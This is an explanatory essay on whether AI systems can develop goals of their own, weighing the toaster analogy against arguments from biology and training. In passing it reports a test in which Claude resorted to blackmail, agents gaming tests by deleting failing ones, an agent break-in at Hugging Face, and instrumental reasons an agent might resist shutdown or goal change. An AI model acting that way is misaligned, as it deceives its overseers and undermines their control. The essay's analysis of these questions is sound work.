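# Can advanced AI systems develop their own goals? The toaster analogy, general-purpose design and the spectrum of machine and biological intelligence

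## What it means for a machine to have a goal of its own

Whether artificial intelligence can have goals of its own is a question in the philosophy of mind and in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. It matters in practice because some AI systems now work for long periods without supervision, browsing the web, writing and running code, and carrying out projects with many steps. If such a system can come to pursue something other than what people gave it to pursue, the danger no longer lies only with those people, and its makers need a way to find out what it is pursuing. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the question familiar in June 2023, when he wrote that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will" (reprinted in Fortune, 2023).

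A good deal of the argument since then turns on two words, "goal" and "own".

### Final and instrumental goals

In everyday speech a goal is something a person wants, but researchers who write about machines usually define it more broadly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. It uses "desired" in a functional sense that doesn't require consciousness, so a corporation can want to maximise shareholder value. On this definition a goal can be exact, like keeping an office within two degrees of 20°C, or loose, like a mathematician's goal of proving a theorem before she knows which one. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) gives a common definition of an agent as anything that can observe its surroundings and act on them to achieve its goals. Establishing that a given system has a goal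 is a separate problem, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) sorts the existing tests into those that look at behaviour and those that look at the mechanism inside.

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone cares about the return itself; people file it to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they care about. Instrumental goals eventually lead to a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. For example, people seem to value their own survival for itself. A designer could build a machine whose only final goal is to compute digits of pi, and it would still have a reason to stay in operation, because it cannot compute digits when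 it is off.

A machine's specified objective is the target that its designers wrote down or rewarded. The finished system may or may not pursue that target, so researchers have to check each case.

### Five senses of "its own"

In the most modest sense, a machine has goals of its own when a person gives it an end and it chooses the subgoals that lead there. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes how advanced agents break a complex goal into a hierarchy of narrower subgoals and executable actions, and how they change strategy as circumstances change. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this weak autonomy, in which the system uses its own judgment about how to act but somebody else defines its goals.

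A learned goal is a goal that a system acquires through training. Engineers train many systems by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) cautions that the trained agent may not adopt the reward function as its goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, writes that it often does not, especially when the system is used in conditions unlike those in training. A learned goal may match the specified objective exactly, but when it differs, it is the system's own in the sense that nobody asked for it.

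People also do something more drastic. They give up one aim in life and take up another. A machine that replaced one final goal with another would have a revised goal. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* reserves the term strong autonomy for systems that set and revise their own goals and values, and it places many current AI systems short of that mark. Bostrom gives a reason to expect such changes to be rare in a capable agent. Subgoals change all the time as new information comes in, but an agent that wants its present final goal achieved will do more to achieve it if it still has that goal next year, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent the change. He also lists exceptions:

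- An agent might adopt the keeping of its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody would otherwise trust it with a bargain.
- Other agents might have preferences about its goals, which gives it a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It might already have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion moves.
- It might drop a part of its goals that costs a lot to store and will almost never matter.

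A self-maintenance goal, such as hunger, is one that a system has because it must keep itself in existence. A survival objective specified by engineers is different, because they could have specified something else. *Human Simulation Computation* (2026), for instance, proposes an AI system whose primary objective is to maintain and enhance its ability to exist and operate, which includes preserving its power and avoiding damage. A computer can do nothing for a year and still be a computer, but a mouse that did nothing would be dead within a month. People who use this sense of "goal" have this difference in mind, though whether it matters to having goals is contested.

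Finally, "wanting" can mean having a felt desire, the kind people know from their own experience. Most technical writing sets this sense aside. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies the psychological terms affect and conation (roughly, valuing and striving) to AI agents, but specifies that they refer to functions and don't imply that the system feels anything. Bostrom makes a similar point with tax returns, which people file without any inner drive to do so. Philosophers who attribute desires to machines often do so on functional grounds too. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of accounts of belief and desire imply that language agents (agents built around a language model) can have both. One of those accounts defines desire entirely by dispositions to behave and think in certain ways, and a system could have all of those dispositions without feeling anything. Similarly,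 an engineer can test for several of the capacities that *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) connects with agency, such as planning, memory, learning and introspection, without first settling whether the machine has experiences.

People who seem to disagree about machine goals often mean different things by "goal." *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and therefore have no meaningful agency. It attributes ChatGPT's different answers to the same question to randomness that its developers built in. This claim about where a system's purpose comes from is compatible with the claim that training can leave a system pursuing something its designers never intended, though one camp would call the result a design error and the other a learned goal. The word "autonomy" is also ambiguous. *Human Attribution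 of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments that varied how autonomous an AI was. It defines autonomy as freedom from outside control together with the generation of one's own goals and means, but a system can be free to choose its means without being free to choose its goals.

Distinguishing these senses leaves some disputes unresolved. Someone who thinks that only self-maintaining things can have goals will say that even the subgoals a chess program chooses are goals only as a figure of speech.

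### Written programs and trained programs

The idea of a learned goal makes little sense for a program that an engineer wrote line by line, because the engineer worked out how to do the task and typed in the steps. A heating controller, for example, may contain a rule that switches the boiler on below 19 degrees, and anyone who can read the code can find that rule and change the temperature.

Present AI systems, by contrast, learn from examples rather than relying on hand-written instructions, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The program is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. Engineers choose a measure of success and run examples through the network. When the output is wrong, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score. After a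 vast number of these shifts to billions of weights, the network scores well. In a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, although nobody wrote a rule for either.

So the engineers specify a measure, which can fail to capture what they meant. Levine gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its makers intend it to benefit users, but they leave "benefit" undefined and score the system by the time people spend on the platform, so content that makes people angry or addicted scores well. Even with a good measure, many different internal procedures can fit the same training data, and which of them training will select is a research problem. Nobody can look up the answer afterwards, the way one could look up the 19 in the heating code. According to Levine, even the engineers who design these systems can often follow the systems' reasoning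 only by reading the text they produce while they work.

Current language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −log *p*, which Levine calls surprise. With logarithms to base 2, a token given probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1, and a token given probability 1/1024 has a surprise of 10. Training adjusts the network to make the average surprise over a huge body of human writing as low as possible. The specified objective is solely to predict text, so truth matters only so far as true sentences are easier to predict.

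The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a reward function scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers reward answers that follow instructions and that people prefer. In the past few years they have added rewards for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and training that shapes the model's personality and values. Several specified objectives have therefore shaped the same set of weights by the end of training.

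The resulting model still only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* describes an agent that receives or infers a task, reasons in turns, acts through a tool, observes the result, revises its plan and continues until some condition ends the episode. The tool may be a web browser or a program that runs code. Anthropic's Claude Code, which the *International AI Safety Report* lists among its examples of AI agents, works on software in this way. Such episodes have become long. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. Levine reports that the time horizon on a suite of software tasks rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026.

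### A toaster, a thermostat, a chess program and a coding agent

Levine puts a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being on one scale of agency and asks what increases along it. Four simple questions help compare machines on this scale, whatever the answer is.

| | Does it detect a gap between the state of things and a target? | Does it choose means? | Who fixed the target? | Can the target change? |
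|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster with a timer | No | No | Manufacturer and user | When the user turns the dial |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | User | When the user changes the setting |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, among legal moves | Programmers | When programmers rewrite or retrain it |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, with many tools | User, within limits that developers set | When the user changes the task; how far the agent can change it is in dispute |

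A toaster's dial sets how long the element heats. Nothing in the machine registers how brown the bread is, so a slice that goes in brown comes out black. The timer arguably compares elapsed time with the dial setting, but the goal of browned toast belongs to the manufacturer and the person using the toaster.

A thermostat does sense what it regulates, so it has become the standard hard case. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's puzzle of what principle could decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has it. Chin and colleagues point out that a person sets the temperature range, so the thermostat sets no goals of its own. Levine shows that its means are also limited, because it can hold the temperature only while its wiring stays as installed. If its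 output is connected to an air conditioner instead of the heater, it responds to a drop in temperature by cooling the room further.

A chess program searches many moves ahead and chooses many subgoals. For example, it may give up a rook to open a line against the king, though nobody told it to do so in that position. But its final goal, checkmate, came from its programmers and doesn't change during play. A human player who is beating a small child may decide to lose, but an ordinary chess program can't make that decision, however well it plays.

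Suppose a user tells a coding agent that an online shop charges tax twice and asks it to repair the fault. The agent reads the code, writes a test that reproduces the fault, runs it, sees it fail, edits a file and runs the test again. It detects a gap between what the code does and what it should do, and it chose to write the test without being told to. The user set the target, but less completely than the rules of chess define checkmate. If the user had asked for cleaner code, the agent would have had to decide what counts as clean before it could tell whether it had finished. The user can also change the task halfway through, and a well-built agent stops when the work turns out to be unsafe or outside its authority.

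The table cannot show whether training gave this agent a goal besides the repair. If its developers rewarded it for passing tests, it might have learned to aim for correct code or just for passing tests. Both goals would lead to the same edit on an ordinary tax bug.

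## The toaster argument: a machine wants nothing

### Andreessen's case

The toaster line comes from *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay published on 6 June 2023. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Most of the essay is a case for optimism. He expects AI to give every child a tutor, speed up science and raise economic growth, and he goes through five feared risks in turn. Under the first, whether AI will kill everyone, he discusses goals in a few paragraphs of the nearly 7,000-word essay.

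Andreessen describes AI as "a computer program like any other", which processes input to generate output and which people own and control. He traces the fear of rebellious machines to stories such as the Prometheus myth, *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", which means attributing to something a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as weight to a number.

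His argument can be set out as premises and a conclusion:

1. Only living things want anything or have goals.
2. Living things have drives because billions of years of evolution prepared them to fight for survival.
3. AI is mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control. It did not evolve, it is not alive, and it will not come alive.
4. So AI has no goals, and to fear that it will develop motives of its own is a category error.

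Andreessen's argument depends mostly on the claim that only living things have goals, which he doesn't defend. His remark about evolution explains where animals got their drives, but it doesn't show that drives can come only from evolution. The point about ownership and control is a separate reassurance that people could stop a machine that misbehaved, which would be useful even if machines did have goals.

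Andreessen has kept to the general position since. Fortune's coverage of the essay quoted him calling AI perhaps the most powerful technology ever invented and still just a "technical development". In January 2026 his firm, a16z, re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation about the essay. That April, in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he said that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, a reason for calm that doesn't depend on whether AI has goals.

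Andreessen's estimate of the technology, however, has risen a great deal. In May 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the leading models were now "as smart as a person", according to TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago* (2026). The same month he discussed a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had resorted to blackmail. According to a published summary of that episode, *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* (2026), he blamed the "doomers" for writing stories about murderous AI, which went into the training data and which the model then acted out. He advised against training an AI on data that says it is supposed to be a killer. The advice is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the toaster analogy, because a toaster doesn't learn how to behave from what people write.

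### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues that a machine could have human intelligence without human motives. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. This definition doesn't specify the goal, so "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker thinks people conflate intelligence with motives because the two evolved together in humans. Natural selection is competitive, and it gave humans both the ability to reason and a desire to beat rivals.

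Three years later, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker compared the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes will one day swoop down and carry off cattle because they can outfly eagles. He added that an engineered system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They write that intelligence, like horns, helps an animal survive but doesn't create an urge to rule. Their examples are two intelligent species, Asian elephants and orangutans. Female elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans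 live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Two examples without measurements are thin evidence for the claim about testosterone, but they are enough for the main point, since an intelligent animal with no interest in rank shows that intelligence alone doesn't produce that interest.

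The same reasoning weakens a popular comparison. AI researcher Stuart Russell describes a "gorilla problem" in which gorillas are stronger than humans but depend on us for their survival, and humans could come to depend on a more intelligent machine in the same way. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that natural selection produced both gorillas and humans, so their history may be a poor guide to a machine it did not produce.

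This argument shows that an AI smarter than us wouldn't necessarily want to rule us. Many people who worry about AI don't assume otherwise. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, holding that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He finds this alarming because it means that an intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily be kind either.

Pinker, Zador and LeCun support Andreessen less than they seem to, because they don't believe that machines lack goals. Pinker calls motivation "a kind of feedback and control", which engineers can build into a machine. Zador and LeCun write that AI can serve whatever goals people set for it. Anyone who accepts these views has to reject the premise that only living things have goals, and ask which goals a particular machine has.

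Their critics usually answer that a machine could seek power without desiring it for its own sake, because power is useful for almost any goal (instrumental convergence). Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complain that Pinker keeps refuting an "alpha-male lust for domination" and never addresses this argument. The complaint was still current in October 2026, when Shapira gave it a podcast segment in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

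The argument has a second difficulty, which was harder to see in 2019. Zador and LeCun are right that no AI system went through natural selection, but a language model learns by predicting text written by people, who did. Their writing is full of rivalry, fear of death and schemes for getting ahead, so a model could pick up patterns of self-preserving behaviour from it without evolving. Anthropic similarly attributes the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). This is a developer's account of its own product and may be wrong, but it describes a way such behaviour could arise that the evolutionary argument does not rule out.

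Pinker also answers a different fear, that an AI would follow an order so literally that it causes a disaster, such as flooding a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He thinks this scenario contradicts itself, because it assumes engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what people meant. He says that understanding what a speaker intends is part of intelligence. In an interview excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he uses the phrase "artificially stupid" for a system that pursues one goal and ignores all others.

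Pinker is probably right about understanding, since today's models are good at working out what people mean. But his own distinction between thinking and wanting weakens his argument. If knowing something is different from wanting it, a machine can know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else. Greater intelligence would help the machine understand the instruction better without giving it any more reason to care about it.

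His other reassurance, that engineers test things before releasing them, depends on how much time the engineers have. In 2015 he thought progress was slow enough to leave plenty of time for testing, and in 2018 he knew of no projects to build an artificial general intelligence. Andreessen now says that several companies have built one.

### Kaplan on instructions and bugs

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, gives the fullest recent statement of the view that machines want nothing. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026, he rejects three assumptions that he attributes to people who fear an AI takeover. One is that intelligence is a quantity on which machines and people can be compared. He thinks it is a judgment, more like beauty. Another is that AI can improve itself without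 limit. He replies that improvement levels off in nearly every real process. For example, a programmer can cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth, but can't make it fetch the page before the user asks.

The remaining assumption is that AI systems will develop goals of their own. Kaplan says that computers have no intentions beyond what people instruct them to do, and he sees no persuasive evidence that this will change. In his view, a superintelligent AI would wait for input, as its designers intended, and a system that does something its user didn't want has a bug.

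He made the point more bluntly to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in September 2026. He called AI takeover "a made-up risk", about as pressing as the chance that aliens will land tomorrow, and said people believe in it because of films. He promised to object whenever Mounk used words that attributed intent to a machine. Kaplan doesn't think AI is safe, though. He compares it to a toy that a child might choke on, a product whose makers failed to foresee what it could do. He wants an independent body to test and approve the more powerful systems. He sees the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face that summer as a similar failure, a badly run test.

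Kaplan's talk of bugs is useful because it keeps attention on the company, which is responsible for its product whatever the product is "trying" to do, and discourages people from inventing a personality to explain a fault. But it covers two very different faults. Some programs crash or print nonsense, and then the work stops. An engineer who expects this will look for the wrong signs in a coding agent that has learned to aim for passing tests instead of correct code, because the agent does skilled work towards the wrong end and may look for another route when one is blocked.

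Kaplan could agree with all of that and still refuse to call the wrong end a goal, in which case the disagreement would be mostly about vocabulary. If he means that no machine *could* pursue an end its makers didn't choose, he needs evidence. Calling such behavior a "bug" isn't evidence, because someone who applies that label to every departure from instructions will never conclude that a machine has a goal of its own, whatever it does.

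The toaster argument describes a machine that waits for input, which fits a chatbot better than an agent. An agent also waits for a task, but then it makes a long series of choices that nobody reviews. Some of those choices follow from the user's instruction, and the rest depend on what the agent learned in training.

### What a toaster and a language model have in common

Andreessen's toaster argument is an analogy, so its strength depends on the shared feature it relies on. People manufacture and own both toasters and language models. Both are physical objects or run on them, and both stop when someone cuts the power. Neither evolved or is alive. For the conclusion to follow, at least one of these features would have to rule out having goals.

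Being owned doesn't show that a machine lacks goals. A farmer owns a sheepdog, and the dog still wants food. Being physical doesn't show it either, since brains are physical too. An off switch limits what a machine can do, but an anaesthetist can make a person unconscious for an afternoon, and nobody infers that patients have no goals. Manufacture is a harder case, because a goal that somebody else put into a thing may or may not belong to it. A toaster doesn't help settle that question, because it has no goals of its own.

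The analogy has a different problem with evolution and life. A toaster isn't alive, but it also can't sense the bread, choose a method or learn from burning a slice. Any of these limitations would explain why it wants nothing, and the conclusion feels obvious because the toaster has all of them at once. To find out whether the absence of life matters by itself, we would need something that isn't alive but can do all the rest. An AI agent fits that description, but whether it has goals is the question in dispute.

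The description of AI as a program like any other has a similar weakness. It is true in the sense Andreessen spells out, that a language model runs on a computer, takes input and produces output. But readers may take it to mean that a model does only what programmers wrote, which is true of the heating controller described earlier but false of a trained network. When Claude blackmailed people in a test, Anthropic's researchers could not fix the behaviour by deleting a line of code. They had to form a theory about the training text and then try to train the behaviour away.

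Kaplan argues that computers have become easier to understand, because a user can click on a chatbot's "thinking" indicator and read how it is interpreting a request. This is more helpful than looking at a list of weights. But the model generates this text, and reading it instead of the weights is roughly like hearing a person explain a decision instead of examining their brain. The text may be accurate, but it can't be checked the way source code can.

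Some of Andreessen's critics pointed out that the people who built the reactor at Chernobyl owned it and did not want it to melt down. People can build a machine and want it to work safely, yet still lose control of it. It is fair to say that people control most AI today, but an argument that they will go on controlling it can't use their control as a premise without assuming what it is meant to prove.

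### From "not alive" to "no goals"

Many readers objected to the word "because" in Andreessen's sentence, which concludes that AI has no goals from the claim that it is not alive, without explaining why one follows from the other. A commenter at The Free Press replied that an AI might develop goals without being alive, or might take the goals people gave it far too seriously. A fellow investor wrote in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* that the sentence could win a prize for how many questionable assumptions it contains.

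A guided missile has a goal in the functional sense. It follows an aircraft through its turns, and a pilot who wants to survive should treat it as having a target. Andreessen could reply that this is a figure of speech, and that a real goal has to matter to whoever has it. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't answer his readers' question of whether AI will kill them, since a missile can kill a pilot even if hitting the aircraft doesn't matter to it.

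Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar, raised a different objection in an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay that he posted. Early on, Andreessen promises an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", with "the machine version of infinite love". Some pages later, he says AI is only code and wants nothing. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. He also predicts that, if asked about a chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his wife, Andreessen would say it was just a language model processing text and wasn't trying to do anything.

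Andreessen has to judge AI's virtues and its dangers by the same standard. In the passage about tutors, he may only mean that the tutor will act as a compassionate person would, whatever goes on inside it. By that standard, an AI can have a goal if it acts as something with that goal would. If goals instead require feeling, then so does compassion, and the children's tutor will have none.

Andreessen was more consistent when he spoke with Rogan in 2026 and praised AI workers for their lack of feelings. He said a human designer resents being asked to redo two weeks of work, whereas the bot says "No problem" and never gets sick or files complaints with human resources, as Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* reported. An employer who believes this can rule out resentment, but he still doesn't know what the bot will do when the quickest way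 to finish a task is one he would have forbidden.

### The demand for a test

Andreessen argues that because people who fear AI want drastic restrictions, they should support their claims with science. He asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know that a danger zone was near, and says the usual answer is that he can't prove it won't happen.

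His demand for a test is fair, and perhaps the best part of his discussion of AI motives, but it fits poorly with his claim that fearing those motives is a category error. If the fear were a category error, no result could support it, and asking for a test would be as pointless as testing whether the number seven has a weight. A test makes sense only if whether AI has motives is a question of fact, in which case the answer could be yes. The demand also applies to him, since he doesn't say what an AI would have to do before he agreed that it had a goal.

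How well his opponents can meet it depends on the claim. The prediction that AI will wipe out humanity is very hard to test in advance, and he is right to press them on it. A claim about learned goals is much easier to test. If researchers suspect that a coding agent has learned to aim only for passing tests, they can check this without deciding whether the agent is alive. For example, they can plant a faulty test that only wrong code will pass and see whether the agent writes wrong code to pass it. Then they can block its usual method and see whether it finds another way to the same result. If it does so over many varied tasks, the suspicion gains support. If its behaviour becomes erratic, or it reports the faulty test to the user, the suspicion loses support.

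A defender of Andreessen can drop the sweeping claim and still keep much of the argument. Present machines may well feel no desire, and they certainly did not inherit the drives of an animal that had to compete for food and mates. Those two points are enough to undercut the film scenario in which a computer wakes up one day and hates its makers. They also mean that anyone who expects an AI to seek survival or power has to explain what, if not evolution, would make it do so. But they don't rule out goals in most other senses of the word. A system without feelings can choose subgoals, and training can leave it with a goal that nobody specified.

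To rule those out as well, a defender of the argument would have to explain what about being alive makes a goal possible. Andreessen doesn't try to explain this, but some biologists and philosophers do.

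## The argument that only living things set goals

A bacterium has to keep making itself. It turns sugar and minerals into proteins, fats and genetic material. The proteins work only if the fluid inside the cell has the right acidity and salts. The membrane and its pumps maintain those conditions, and the cell builds both from the fats and proteins it has made. If one of these processes stops for long, the others stop too, and the bacterium decomposes. A candle flame also needs a steady supply of fuel, but it doesn't build its own wick. In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named the bacterium's kind of self-production autopoiesis.

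Autopoiesis gives biologists a way to say what is good or bad for a bacterium without mentioning minds. Sugar helps the bacterium keep producing itself, and poison stops it. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in short straight runs, which get longer when the sugar concentration around it is rising, so it drifts towards food. In the theory of biological autonomy, which Matteo Mossio has helped to develop, a system is an agent if its own organisation makes its behaviour possible and the behaviour helps to maintain that organisation. The bacterium meets both conditions, because it uses the sugar it finds to build the filaments it swims with. A thermostat also regulates its surroundings, but the warmth benefits the people in the house and doesn't help to maintain the thermostat.

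The best support for Andreessen's premise that only living things have goals is the view that all other goals derive from the goal of self-maintenance. On this view, a thing that doesn't have to maintain itself has no goals.

### Jaeger's three differences

Johannes Jaeger, who works on biology and philosophy in Vienna, makes the fullest case against machine goals on these grounds in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024). He lists what general intelligence requires, including reasoning, learning, and the ability to set and adjust one's own goals. He argues that organisms have this last ability because they manufacture themselves. In his account, an organism's primary goal is to go on existing, and "nobody told it to do so". Having this goal takes no thought or intention, so even a bacterium has it.

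A program, by contrast, gets its target function (the score it has to improve) from a person. Jaeger applies this to language models too. Their makers leave the details to training, but they still set the task of completing phrases. He doesn't expect larger models to change this, because he thinks models are complex in a different way from cells. A long calculation can surprise the people who run it, but it follows rules they fixed beforehand, whereas a cell's chemical processes keep producing the structures that steer those processes.

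Jaeger's next difference is embodiment. Engineers deliberately separate software from hardware, so that one laptop can run both a chess program and tax software. Cells have no such separation. Genes look a little like software, with enzymes as the machinery that reads them. But genes also encode those enzymes, which have to fold into shape in the cell's fluid before they can read anything. Jaeger says the genes don't code for this folding, which depends on the whole cell. A program, by contrast, doesn't build the chip it runs on, and a robot's cameras and arms come from a factory.

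Jaeger's remaining distinction is between small and large worlds, terms he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world such as chess, every problem has a defined start and finish and a limited set of moves. An animal lives in a large world, where it first has to work out what the problem is. Jaeger argues that an algorithm can't do this because it would fall into a regress. To search for a solution, it needs to know which facts are relevant, but to find those facts it has to search everything that might be relevant, and that search again requires knowing where to look. He says nothing is relevant in itself to a program. A bacterium avoids the regress because evolution gave it mechanisms that tell food from poison, and the difference matters to it because it has to stay alive.

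Jaeger then argues that only a thing that makes itself has goals of its own. A program doesn't make itself or the machine it runs on, and the only thing that matters in its world is a score that somebody else supplied. He concludes that it "acts on behalf of an agent, or it does not act at all". He would like people to stop saying "AI agent", and he considers it extremely unlikely that a machine with aims of its own will escape human control. He does see dangers in what people do with AI, especially deception, and he wants governments to regulate it.

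Jaeger's claim about large worlds has held up least well. When he wrote the paper in 2023, language models mostly answered prompts, and he saw very little progress on ambiguity and common sense since the 1950s. A coding agent that gets a vague complaint about an online shop has to work out which of several thousand files are relevant. The sixteen-hour time horizon that Levine reports comes from test tasks, which usually have a clear measure of success and so don't fully represent the large world. But a repair job of that length still involves many decisions about what to ignore. Jaeger could answer that the agent learned what matters from people, who wrote its training text and scored its work. That may be right, but it is weaker than the claim that algorithms can't cope with ill-defined problems at all.

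Even if people supplied the score a system was trained on, it doesn't follow that the system acts on their behalf. Suppose a coding agent has learned to make tests pass by any means, and deletes one that keeps failing. Its developers ran the training that produced this habit, but they wanted working code, so it's odd to say that the agent deleted the test for them. Jaeger's biology supports a claim about where the goal came from, but it doesn't settle whose interests the goal serves, which is what matters to someone who relies on the code.

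He has since extended the argument on the podcast Brain Inspired, where he presents the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a basic difference between organisms and AI. He also discusses *The Cyborg Myth*, his paper against the idea that people could gradually replace themselves with machine parts. He is writing a book called *Beyond the Age of Machines*.

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of life, in which organisms had to find food and avoid being eaten. They think it unlikely that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own, and attribute any agency that machines seem to have to the people who made them. Harvey (2024) argues instead from engineering practice that AI developers have so far mostly built tools, which have no motivations. If robots did take over, Harvey would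 blame human users, since "the robots could not care less". Harvey's argument leaves open what would happen if developers tried to build something other than tools.

### Boden on needs and feelings

The philosopher Margaret Boden, who wrote about AI from the 1970s until her death in 2025, based her argument on needs. Her 2018 Aeon essay, *Robot says: Whatever*, opens with John Marcher, a character in a Henry James novella to whom no other person has ever really mattered. Boden writes that this sets him apart from other people but not from AI systems, "for which nothing matters".

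Boden traces human motives to the needs that the psychologist Abraham Maslow listed in 1943, which run from food and safety through love and esteem to self-fulfilment. Much of what people want is several steps away from these needs. A man queuing for rye bread may be hungry, but he may also want to paint the loaf or test it for ergot, a poisonous fungus. Boden thinks that such a chain of reasons, followed far enough, leads to a need, whereas a computer's goals lead back to the goals of some person. She also thinks it makes no sense to imagine a future AI having needs, because only things that exist independently, meaning organisms, can have them, while a program either works or doesn't.

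Boden also argues that computers have no feelings about their goals. DeepMind's program AlphaGo felt no satisfaction when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, whereas Garry Kasparov was devastated when a computer beat him at chess in 1997. Her New York Times obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), quotes her as writing that robots "certainly won't want to" take over, because a computer's goals "are empty of feeling".

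Something can have needs without having feelings, though. A bacterium needs sugar and, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing about it. If goals require feeling, the bacterium has no goals, and Jaeger can't build on that example. If goals require only needs, it doesn't matter that AlphaGo felt no satisfaction. Boden gives separate reasons to think that machines lack self-maintenance goals and that they lack felt desires, and a critic could accept either without the other.

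*meh bots* (2018), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, agrees with Boden that no computer at the time had anything like human motivation, but it finds no convincing account of why human motives are special. She relies a good deal on social life, and the post asks whether a child who grew up alone would have no more motives than a computer. It also points out that a machine can do harm without caring about anything. For example, a self-driving car with the goal of avoiding collisions might force everyone else off the road.

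### The danger of organism-like machines

Some writers accept that today's machines have no needs but worry about what would happen if someone built one that did. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, argues that an AI that doesn't produce itself reflects only its programmers' priorities, while a truly autonomous AI would have its own values. People could influence those values only in the limited way that adults influence children. Developers want a system that works without supervision and still serves human purposes like a tool. Bruiger suspects that there is little middle ground between a tool and an autonomous system, because people lose control of a system as it becomes more autonomous.

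Hossaini's essay *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025) first appeared in 2019 and is part of an issue of the journal *Organisms* on what AI can learn from biology. Hossaini accepts the distinction between organisms and machines and agrees with Pinker that intelligence doesn't motivate anything by itself. He concludes that people who fear a superintelligent computer fear the wrong thing. Evolution produced agency long before intelligence, so machines might also acquire agency first.

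Hossaini gives examples of creatures and devices that do clever things without thinking. Bees can solve counting tasks by flying past objects in a particular way, with no concept of number. A slime mould solved a notoriously hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. In 1998 researchers described a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, and its poor vision and small memory helped. Hossaini says that if such a robot could also produce its own replacements, it could spread like zebra mussels, an invasive shellfish, and do great damage without being intelligent. He calls machines that seek energy and reproduce "biodigital agents".

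This argument depends on a condition that is hard to meet. Building another robot is far harder for a robot than steering around furniture, and Hossaini doesn't name a machine that can do it. He usefully points out that the biological argument is reassuring only as long as machines stay unlike organisms, and that engineers could make them more like organisms, deliberately or by accident.

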